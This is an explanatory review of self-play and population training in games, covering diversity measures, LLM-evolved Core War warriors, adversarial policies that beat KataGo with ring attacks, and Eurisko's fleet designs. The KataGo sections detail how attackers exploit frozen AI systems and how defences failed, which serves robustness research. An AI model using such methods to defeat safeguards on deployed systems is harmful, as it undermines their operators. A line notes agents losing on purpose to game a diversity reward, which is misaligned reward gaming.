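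Straka first reported 199 wins and 70 losses against the two highest-ranked humans, both of whom knew they were playing a bot. A later count of games on all of the two players' known accounts, up to 20 September 2026, gives 221 wins and 85 losses. In that count, the agent won 189 to 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 to 18 against shimatetsu. The team released its code, other people built on it, and by the time Straka wrote up the project, the agent had dropped to second on the ladder.

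In the conference version of the paper, Straka and Schmid say they deliberately dropped imitation of human games, rewards for intermediate progress and population-based self-play. Straka's previous agent had used all three. It began by imitating people. Plain self-play then led it to attack constantly, which took it into the top 100 but failed against players who could defend. Adding rewards for gaining land and armies, and a pool of three opponents, brought it into the top 25. Straka thinks most of this improvement came from the rewards.

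The version of the new agent that played on the ladder used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. In direct matches, this average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network over most of training and 32 points stronger at the end. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average may retain the ability to handle opponents that the latest network no longer meets. That would provide one of the benefits of an opponent pool with almost no extra computation, but they did not test this explanation.

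### Does strength require a population?

The results in Stratego and Generals.io show that a single policy can beat the best humans at these games. They leave open whether a population would add anything, because neither team trained an otherwise identical agent with one. Straka and colleagues instead tested weight averaging, move selection and intermediate rewards, and Sokota and colleagues tested their schedules and move selection.

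In AlphaStar's controlled ablations, exploiters helped in short StarCraft runs. In Rudolph and colleagues' controlled comparisons on small hidden-information games, neither PSRO nor neural fictitious self-play outperformed well-tuned policy-gradient methods. A comparison between AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent is not controlled, because the two systems differ in game, network and kind of reward.

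Hidden information can't explain why AlphaStar used a league and the Generals.io and Stratego agents didn't, since all three games have it. Non-transitivity, where strategies beat one another in circles, may be part of the explanation. Generals.io has one kind of unit, and when two armies meet, the larger one wins but loses as many units as the smaller one had. StarCraft has many types of unit with different strengths, which gives strategies more ways to counter each other. But Straka and colleagues summarise their tournaments between saved agents with Elo ratings, which can't show how non-transitive Generals.io is. Stratego also fits this explanation poorly, because its secret arrangements can beat one another in circles and a single randomising policy still copes.

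Discovering strategies seems to be a bigger obstacle in StarCraft than in Stratego or Generals.io. A policy can only mix strategies it has learned to play, and AlphaStar learned very little without human games. In Stratego, a new idea needs far less preparation before it works, and in Generals.io, the short starting distances gave the agent early wins to learn from. A league that starts from human play and regularly resets its exploiters to human play can keep unusual strategies available while they are still too weak to win on their own.

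Regularisation doesn't clearly distinguish the systems either, because AlphaStar also had a penalty, and removing it lowered its rating by 380 Elo points. AlphaStar was penalised for departing from human play, while Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent were only encouraged to stay random. Encouraging randomness may be enough when random play can find good strategies, but random actions are very unlikely to produce a working air force in StarCraft.

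More computing power can replace some of these aids. Straka's first agent learned from 143 million samples, and the second made several hundred times as many decisions. In a controlled test of the second agent's training, intermediate rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours but only about 90 after 48. However, AlphaStar's agents had at least as much experience as the Generals.io agent, so the number of steps doesn't explain why one project used a league and the other didn't. The explanation is probably the amount of experience relative to the difficulty of the game. Testing whether StarCraft needs a league would require training a single agent with the newer methods and the computing power of all twelve league agents.

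High rankings also don't show how hard an agent is to exploit. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, and Mithraaaa had 256 to find one in the Generals.io agent. Their defeats are therefore better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games. But neither player had the millions of practice games that a trained exploiter gets, and such exploiters have beaten superhuman Go programs.

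## How is strategic diversity measured, and does training for it help?

A larger population doesn't necessarily contain more strategies. If twenty agents all send the Guard fleet, they all have the same weakness. Researchers have therefore devised measures of diversity, and some training methods reward agents for raising them. Different measures can give conflicting results for the same population, and a higher diversity score doesn't always mean stronger play.

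### Different actions or different results

Agents show behavioural diversity when they act differently in the same situation, and response diversity when they get different results against the same opponents. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) defines the two separately and then combines them.

Two policies might both send Guard, one approaching from the north and the other from the south. Every steering order differs, but the salvo formula ignores direction, so both get the same result against every enemy. Two other policies might differ in only one decision, such as whether to fire at extreme range, and beat different opponents because of it.

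Behaviour is easier to measure than results against different opponents. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced expected action variation, roughly the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population choose different actions in the same situation. It works in any game, including cooperative ones, but they point out that different actions may lead to identical outcomes. Measuring results takes many matches, and two policies may look identical only because nobody has tested them against an opponent that just one of them can beat.

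### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure of response diversity that ignores weak agents. If pᵢ is agent i's share of the equilibrium and φ(i, j) is its average result against agent j, then

effective diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of agents. In other words, draw two fleets from the equilibrium lottery, record how much the first one wins by, and count a loss or draw as zero. Effective diversity is the average over many draws. For the three fleets, the pairs that count are:

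- Guard against Attack: 3/8 × 1/8 × 20 = 0.9375
- Light against Guard: 1/2 × 3/8 × 5 = 0.9375
- Attack against Light: 1/8 × 1/2 × 15 = 0.9375

The total is 2.81 points. Adding a second copy of Light doesn't change it, because the two copies split Light's half of the lottery. A population of just Attack and Guard scores zero, because its equilibrium is to send Guard every time. Any other population with one dominant agent also scores zero.

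Zero isn't necessarily a bad score, though. Adding the blended fleet, which never loses to the other three, reduces effective diversity to zero, but a commander who has it can no longer lose on average.

Balduzzi and colleagues want a population to exploit weak opponents as well as avoid losing. Their measure, effective diversity, is therefore based on how strongly the best agents exploit one another. Increasing it is a different goal from reducing exploitability.

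### Diversity as volume

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) measures diversity geometrically. Each agent's results against a set of opponents form a row of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. The agents' arrows span a large volume if they point in very different directions and almost none if they are nearly identical. A determinant gives this volume.

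The measure, called expected cardinality, imagines drawing a random group of agents, where groups that span more volume are more likely. It is the average size of the group drawn. If M is the payoff matrix and Mᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, then

expected cardinality = Σ λ / (1 + λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, which describe how far the arrows spread in each independent direction. For the three fleets they are 650, 650 and 0, so the expected cardinality is 2 × 650/651, or almost exactly 2. It can't reach 3 because Light's results follow from the other two: against every opponent, they equal −(Attack's result + 3 × Guard's result)/4.

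Expected cardinality depends on the units used for the margins. Writing a 20-point margin as 0.20 instead of 20 lowers it from 2.00 to 0.12, although the fleets haven't changed. It can also move in the opposite direction from effective diversity. The last column below shows how much the best mixture of each population can lose on average when the opponent may use any of the four fleets.

| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Exploitability of the best mixture |
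|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, Guard, Light | 2.81 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| The same with the blended fleet | 0 | 3.96 | 0 |

In this case, expected cardinality rises as the population becomes less exploitable, but that isn't true in general. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines diversity measures that reward a population for enlarging its "gamescape", the set of all result rows it can produce by mixing its members. The paper proves that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower exploitability.

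For example, take the original three fleets and suppose the only known opponent is Guard. A population of Guard and Light can score anything from 0 to +5 against it, while a population of Attack and Light can score anything from −20 to +5. The second range contains the first, so the second population has the larger gamescape. But it is also more exploitable, because, as before, its best mixture can lose 7.5 points, compared with 1.875 for Guard and Light. Attack increases the measured diversity by losing badly to Guard, and Yao and colleagues warn that a poorly tuned diversity reward can encourage agents to lose on purpose for this reason.

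Their alternative rewards a new policy for having action probabilities far from those of every mixture of the existing policies. This distance measures behaviour, so it doesn't depend on which opponents are in the population. If the set of possible mixtures grows and keeps all the old ones, the best mixture can't become more exploitable. It may not become less exploitable, though, since a policy that plays terrible moves is also far from the others. The method therefore adds the distance to the ordinary reward for winning, and someone has to choose how much weight to give each.

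Yao and colleagues added this reward to PSRO, which grows a population one best response at a time. In Goofspiel with eight cards, the resulting agents won 58% of their games against ordinary PSRO, 63% against a parallel version and 64% against an earlier method that trains for effective diversity. The method also produced less exploitable agents in Leduc poker and on a table of results between 888 StarCraft policies. The best balance between winning and distance differed from game to game, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it.

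### Choosing who trains against whom

The earlier method in that comparison, rectified Nash response, comes from Balduzzi and colleagues. Each agent in the equilibrium trains only against the agents that it already beats or draws with, because training an agent on its weaknesses can erase what makes it different. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a rock agent that learns to beat paper becomes more like scissors, and if all three agents train this way, they become more alike.

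Rectified Nash response beat self-play, fictitious play and ordinary PSRO in both allocation games that Balduzzi and colleagues tested. In Yao and colleagues' Goofspiel tests, however, it won only 39% of its games against ordinary PSRO. Balduzzi and colleagues anticipated a problem that may explain this result. In a game where every agent has its own peculiar weakness, the method can fill the population with narrow specialists.

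*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) compared nine patterns of who trains against whom, each described as a graph with arrows between agents. An arrow can go one way, so that agent A learns from its matches against B but B doesn't. All the agents train at the same time, unlike in PSRO.

The simplest game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one rock can be stronger than another. When four agents all trained against one another, they had the same objective and tended to converge on the same strategy, then cycle through rock, paper and scissors together. When they trained in a one-way ring, each learning to beat the next, they tended to specialise in different strategies. Some agents still changed strategy, but usually one at a time, so the group continued to cover all three moves.

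More diverse populations also performed better in this game and in Colonel Blotto. The comparison somewhat overstates how diverse a typical population is, because Garnelo and colleagues trained 15 populations with each pattern and kept the ten with the highest effective diversity. Testing agents against a diverse group also gave ratings closer to their true strength than testing them against a uniform group.

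The results were different in StarCraft II. Each population had four agents that started by imitating human play and used one race on one map.

| Training pattern | Best agent's win rate | Unit types built | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| Ring plus one agent that plays all | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Self-play | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Rectified Nash response | 43% | 63% | 3% |
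| Ring | 30% | 74% | 12% |

The ring was now the weakest pattern, and training everyone against everyone gave the most variety instead of the least. Self-play produced no measured diversity but was only three points behind the best result.

The table provides little evidence about whether strategic diversity helps. Its diversity score measures behaviour by comparing how often agents build each type of unit, and it uses only the most similar pair, so two near-identical agents are enough to bring it to zero. The win rate is for the single best agent against a fixed set of scripted opponents, so it doesn't reflect how well a group of specialists covers one another's weaknesses.

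### More agents, or more maps

McKee and colleagues varied population size without rewarding diversity directly. They trained populations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents on a grid version of Capture the Flag with two agents per team. The populations reached Elo ratings of 751, 936, 1,042, 1,123 and 1,145, respectively. By the Elo formula, the population of 16 would be expected to win about 91% of matches against the single agent. Almost half of the gain came from adding a second agent, and going from 8 to 16 agents added only 22 points.

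Larger populations also helped in Overcooked, where two agents cook together. They made no difference in HarvestPatch, where six agents share apples that regrow more slowly if the group picks too many, or in Traffic Navigation, where eight agents try to reach their destinations without colliding. Expected action variation rose with population size in all four games, so the agents' actions became more varied even where this brought no benefit.

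The experiment can't separate diversity from the other effects of having more partners and opponents. Each population trained until its rewards stopped improving, so the larger ones may also have had more experience in total.

Varying the maps also had a large effect. In a separate set of Capture the Flag runs, single agents trained on one map reached a rating of 258 on maps they hadn't seen, while those trained on 10,000 maps reached 1,369. An agent that looks overfitted to its opponents may therefore be overfitted to the terrain, and a more varied population wouldn't fix that. However, adding maps eventually lowered ratings on a map that all the agents had trained on, from a peak of 1,245 with 100 training maps to 1,124 with 10,000.

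Another way to get different agents is to give them different attitudes to risk. *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a setting τ, between 0 and 1. As an agent learns, it gives weight τ to results that are better than expected and 1 − τ to results that are worse. At 0.5 the agent learns in the ordinary way. At 0.9 a result better than expected counts nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount, which makes the agent bold, and at 0.1 the agent is cautious.

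The agents train against one another while population-based training, in the narrow sense, adjusts their risk settings. Jiang and colleagues report distinct styles of play and results that match or beat other methods. The method doesn't need to reward agents for being different, so they can't exploit such a reward by losing in unusual ways. But the copying step could spread one risk setting through the whole population if bold or cautious agents won consistently.

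### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. Its best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. For fleets, the cells might be ranges of shots and interceptions:

1. Fill some of the cells with random designs.
2. Pick a stored design and change it slightly.
3. Test the new design and find the cell it belongs to.
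4. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it beats the cell's current score, then return to step 2.

Light would survive this process despite its low average score, because it competes only with other fleets that have many shots and few interceptors. The kind of variety depends on which cells the designer chooses. If the cells were hull colours, the search would find a good fleet in every colour, but they might all use the same strategy.

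In a contest, a design's score and behaviour also depend on its opponent. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between the two sides. In one game, a cat chases a mouse and is twice as fast but can't turn sharply. The method first searches for many ways to catch a fixed set of mice, then picks some of the resulting cats and searches for many ways to escape them.

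The original version picked opponents that behaved differently. Anne and colleagues instead hold a tournament and group the cats by which mice are easiest and hardest for them. They then take the best cat from each group, so the mice face different kinds of challenge.

Each set of cats gets two worst-case scores, and a score above 0.5 means that the cat caught the mouse. "Robustness" is the highest worst-case score that any single cat achieves across all the mice. "Expertise" uses the best cat in the set against each mouse and reports the score for the most difficult mouse.

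| How the method picks opponents | Robustness of the cats | Expertise of the cats |
|---|---|---|
| By tournament | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| By behaviour | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| At random | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Even with tournament selection, every cat failed against some mouse, but for each mouse the set contained a cat that could catch it. The three-fleet game has the same gap between using one strategy and choosing from a set. A player who must always send the same fleet does best with Guard, which can lose by 5 points, while a player who sees the enemy's fleet before choosing can always win by at least 5. A varied set is therefore most valuable to a player who can identify the opponent in time to pick the right response.

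The tournament method found stronger solutions in all three test games, which also included Pong and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. Its effect on variety was less consistent. Anne and colleagues also counted the different kinds of challenge each set presented. Tournament selection scored clearly higher than random selection for the mice (62% to 53%), but lower for one side in Pong (40% to 52%) and slightly lower for both sides in the two-against-two chase.

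### Programs written by language models

Quality-diversity search needs a way to change a solution without breaking it. Random changes rarely work in computer code, but a language model can rewrite a program sensibly. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits Dharna, Lu and Clune with being the first to have language models write competing game policies, in 2025. It also reports that Bachrach and colleagues used language models within PSRO to write programs for checkers.

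Kumar and colleagues worked with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each. They can overwrite one another's code, and the goal is to make the others crash. In Digital Red Queen, a language model rewrites warriors over many rounds. Each round uses MAP-Elites to find a warrior that does well against the winners of all previous rounds. MAP-Elites groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch.

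For comparison, the researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 96% of the human warriors, but on average each beat or drew with only 28%. The researchers then ran the full process 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human warriors not used in the process. Generality, the share of these that a winner beats or draws with, rose over the rounds, and one of the best warriors reached 85%.

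Playing against the full history also reduced cycling. It produced 77% fewer groups of three warriors that beat one another in a circle than runs in which each new warrior met only the latest winner. When Kumar and colleagues removed the separate MAP-Elites cells, so that all candidates competed for a single place, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. Variety during the search therefore helped even though each round produced only one winner.

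Across the 96 runs, however, the winners' results against the human warriors grew more similar from round to round, while their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. The fitted trend implies that full convergence would take exponentially many rounds.

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to maritime capture the flag with three agents on each side. Their reinforcement learning policies had failed to beat handwritten programs, so they used a language model to improve the handwritten ones. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of test opponents and doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion does worst against. It plays 20 games per opponent before confirming a champion, because scores from the usual three games barely correlated with scores from longer tests.

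FAMOU and ShinkaEvolve, an existing system, were compared using the same language model. FAMOU's programs won 74% of games against five opponents used in training and 62% against five new ones, while ShinkaEvolve's won 78% and 34%. ShinkaEvolve seeks variety by rejecting programs that are too similar to earlier ones, but it always tests programs against the same opponents. The comparison suggests that varied programs are not enough if the opponents never change. However, FAMOU used more computing power because its tests were longer.

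Li and colleagues also removed FAMOU's features one at a time, with a single run for each version. Removing the longer tests lowered the combined score most, from 0.52 to 0.39. Removing the champions from the opponent pool lowered it to 0.45, a difference that could be due to chance. At a 2026 competition, the final program came first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation, so it also worked against other teams' strategies.

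### Does competition make strong agents alike?

Kumar and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits, such as eyes. Part of the similarity may arise because agents' results have to become more alike as they approach a perfect score, however differently they play. Two warriors that each beat half of the test opponents might have beaten entirely different ones, but two that each beat 90% must get the same result against at least 80% of them. All 96 runs also used the same language model, which may favour certain tactics even when the code looks different.

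The idea that competition reduces variety fits the narrow tip of the spinning top but not Colonel Blotto. In Garnelo and colleagues' StarCraft runs, agents that all trained against one another stayed more varied than agents trained by self-play, even though they all had the same objective.

Separate runs can also resemble each other even when each one contains varied strategies. If 96 navies each solved the three-fleet game, they would all arrive at the same random mix of fleets, and each would still need all three.

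## Can a superhuman self-play agent still lose to a weak opponent?

Strong agents that play alike can share a weakness that none of them ever exploits. Several superhuman Go programs share such a weakness. An adversarial program that loses to human amateurs has beaten the strongest public Go program in more than 90% of games, and people have learned to copy its method.

### Average strength and the worst case

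A win rate is an average over whichever opponents happen to turn up. If opponent w turns up with probability d(w), and φ(v, w) is again the average result of policy v against w, then

average strength = Σ d(w) φ(v, w)

worst case = the lowest φ(v, w) over all possible opponents w

An opponent that an agent meets once in 10,000 games can beat it every time and lower its win rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Exploitability is the most an opponent can win by playing the best response to the agent, so it depends only on the worst case, however rare that case is.

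In self-play, an agent trains only on positions that arise in games against a copy of itself, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible in Go. If neither side steers towards a certain kind of position, neither learns to handle it, and neither loses a game because of it. The convergence theorems for fictitious play don't rule this out, because they assume that each new policy is a true best response.

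Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player would not need to randomize its moves, and no opponent could exploit it. A program that beats champions but loses to a weak player is therefore far from perfect.

### Winning by lying on the ground

An adversarial policy is one trained only to beat a single fixed opponent, called the victim. It resembles an exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that the victim has stopped learning. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such policies against simulated robots that had learned by self-play against old versions of their opponents. The adversaries could observe the victims' actions but not their networks. They trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

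In one game, a humanoid runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stops the runner in 47% of games, and an adversarial blocker stops it in 86%. The adversarial blocker never stands up, and the sight of its contorted body on the ground disrupts the runner's movements.

The researchers confirmed this by hiding the blocker's real position from the runner. The table gives the share of games that the blocker wins.

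| | Runner that sees the blocker | Runner that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversary** | 86% | 1% |

The runner does better with sight against an ordinary blocker but far worse with it against the adversary. If we solve this table like the fleet game, the runner should use the sighted policy about 66% of the time and the blind one 34%, which limits either blocker to a 57% win rate. A new adversary trained against that mixture might win more often.

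Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. Such opponents did win 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout, however. The attack also worked less well against some victims. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against the two other victims.

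These robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

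The adversary trained in a similar way, with three changes:

1. It played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but couldn't read the numbers inside it.
3. It started from a random network and faced an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

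The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to prevent this and trained a second adversary, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

| KataGo's visits per move | Second adversary's win rate | Games |
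|---|---|---|
| No search, with patch | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with patch | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096, without patch | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million, without patch | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million, without patch | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures could be off by more than 10 points because they are based on only 50 games. Still, more search clearly reduces the weakness without removing it.

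In Go, a group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with the spinning-top account, in which strong play is mostly transitive. That account still allows a weak strategy to beat a much stronger one, as Light beats Guard from two groups below. The top's narrow tip does not mean that a strong agent can do without unusual opponents.

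One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match where he had a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Commentators had expected him to win one game at most. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

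The automated adversary transferred poorly to programs it hadn't trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Human players adapted better and used rings to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### What the defences left open

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions from the attack to start 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won with rings, but they were built in a slightly different way.

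Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. For the second defence, they replaced the convolutional network KataGo used, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, by training a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

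| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
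| After nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the table doesn't rank the defences. A low figure may also mean that the attacker trained badly. Three of the adversaries in the arms race each did poorly against the version of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions, even when they searched heavily.

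The arms race did increase the computation needed for an attack. The ninth adversary needed 26% as much as the program it attacked. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5%, but it stopped improving while it was still losing nearly every game against an opponent using 4,096 visits. The original attack had carried over to higher search levels much more easily.

A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers has done better in a narrower test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built this network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and trained it on a million human games. The original adversary beat it in 24% of games and beat a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games in 70%. Each network played 720 games, each starting from one of 24 positions with a ring already under way. The adversary was not retrained against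 the new network, and Tseng and colleagues found that such retraining restored the attack on every defence they tried.

In 2026, the KataGo project released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that they give stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks, so their worst-case performance is unknown. Every defence that researchers have attacked with a newly trained adversary has failed.

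### Too little variety, or poor generalisation?

One explanation for the weakness is that self-play provides too few kinds of opponent. Tseng and colleagues found that a different architecture didn't remove the weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause, since an agent that only plays opponents of its own strength and style has little reason to explore.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the value of varied opponents in two small games. They used populations in the wider sense, training one main agent against many opponents that differed only in their random starting networks. In laser tag, with 20 to 80 opponents, new adversaries generally needed more training to beat the main agent, and larger populations gave more protection. In the other game, where one agent has to work out which of two landmarks its opponent is defending,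 training against more than two opponents gave no significant further benefit.

The evidence is modest, because results in laser tag varied widely and some agents trained by plain self-play were already hard to exploit. The method also requires much more computation. Every opponent trains for as long as the main agent, so using 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as training the main agent alone. KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days by the time of the attack, and adding even 20 opponents trained for that long would bring the total to more than 300,000 GPU-days.

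The other explanation is that the network generalises badly. Adding rings to training taught the defended programs to handle the rings they had met, but they still lost to slightly different ones, which suggests that a lack of rings in training was not the whole problem. People find these differences unimportant, and even a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

A KataGo developer combined the two explanations in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the defence experiments. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also come in an enormous number of kinds, depending on features such as their size, the empty space inside them, and the state of the group they enclose. Just ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations, and an adversary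 needs to find only one that the network misjudges.

The gift attack exploits the opposite error, in which the network applies a learned pattern too widely. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that changing this rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters in normal games, where similar shapes are usually harmless, so training against more opponents that play normally would probably reinforce the mistake.

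Training on human games doesn't seem to prevent the weakness either. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network never trained by self-play, yet it lost most of its games once a ring had begun to form. Its training data came from many strong players, but rings are presumably rare in their games too, so a population with many styles can still lack the one that would expose the weakness.

The results suggest that the worse a network generalises, the more variety it needs in training. Variety may still be useful, because the defences made attacks harder and nobody has tested a really broad population on Go. The nine adversaries in the arms race descended from one another, and all of them used rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO, or the regularised method behind DeepNash, which might discover such attacks during training.

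### Practice against a frozen program

These adversaries arguably had an unrealistic advantage. They played huge numbers of games against a program that never changed, and the Go adversaries could also query its network. An opponent who meets a program for the first time in a tournament has had neither opportunity.

This is reassuring when attackers can't get a copy of the program, or a similar one, and have few games to learn from. The automated adversary's poor results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that even access to a related program may not be enough for an automated attacker that only repeats what worked before. A navy could keep a trained policy secret far more easily than the developers of a public Go program could.

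The objection is much weaker once somebody has discovered an attack that people can understand. The adversary had already practiced for thousands of GPU-days, so the Go expert needed only its game records to learn the attack. Other players then used the same idea against programs whose networks they had never seen.

A program that keeps learning is also harder to exploit. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a defender who can observe each attack and retrain quickly may have the advantage, but this doesn't help if the first loss is unacceptable. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. An attacker with a copy of the frozen model then has unlimited time to practise against it.

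## What did the Eurisko program find when it designed war fleets in 1981?

Eurisko, a much older program than the Go adversaries, found weaknesses in the rules of a game rather than in one opponent. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used it to design fleets for a naval-style wargame set in space, and won a national tournament with them in 1981 and 1982. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) is the main account of how the program worked.

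### A tournament of fleet designs

The wargame, Trillion Credit Squadron, is part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and the fleets then fight in pairs. A ship design has about 50 features, such as armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Each feature has roughly ten settings, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship.

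Players have much less to decide during the battles. They choose the range, which ships to put in the battle line or hold in reserve, and what to shoot at. Lenat calls most of the battles tactically trivial, so a strategy in this game is mainly a choice of fleet, as it was in the three-fleet example.

In *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, Metz describes several hundred players gathering in a banquet hall in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend of 1981. The tournament was a six-round knockout, so at most 64 of them could have entered fleets. Lenat had never played the game before.

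Eurisko's tournament was also one of three national tournaments that year. According to the blog post *Note to Self* (2025), the winners of the other two, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, used conventional fleets, and there was no play-off.

### From battles to design rules

Eurisko stored its knowledge as concepts, each with a list of labelled entries. Lenat typed in 146 concepts for Traveller, including armour, agility and each type of weapon. Every concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with experience. Energy guns started at 500 and dropped to 100, because simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to them.

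The program also had heuristics, which are rules of thumb in the form "if this is true, try that". These were concepts too, so one heuristic could change another. Eurisko once loosened a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was never relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one that prohibited that replacement.

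To design fleets, the program repeated these steps:

1. Change the current fleet, for example by altering the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discard any illegal design.
2. Simulate a battle against an earlier fleet.
3. List the differences between the two fleets, and write several general rules that would each have favoured the winner.
4. Check these rules against the records of past battles. If more than one survives, build fleets that follow one rule and break the others, and let them fight.
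5. Use the surviving rules to guide the next changes.

Lenat started Eurisko with a fleet of about 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour and one enormous gun. Most human entrants brought similar fleets, and the game's designers had calculated that this kind was the best possible. Eurisko's first changes to the design were random, but the results soon favoured a larger number of smaller ships with heavier armour.

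Eurisko also arrived at a more general rule of choosing values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships instead of the permitted 100, and most of them were only slightly more agile than the minimum.

Eurisko's rules could be useful even when the reasoning behind them was wrong. Energy guns, which can't hit anything at long range, failed, and Eurisko concluded that weapons with this limitation are probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was good advice, although the guns had failed because of armour, not their short range.

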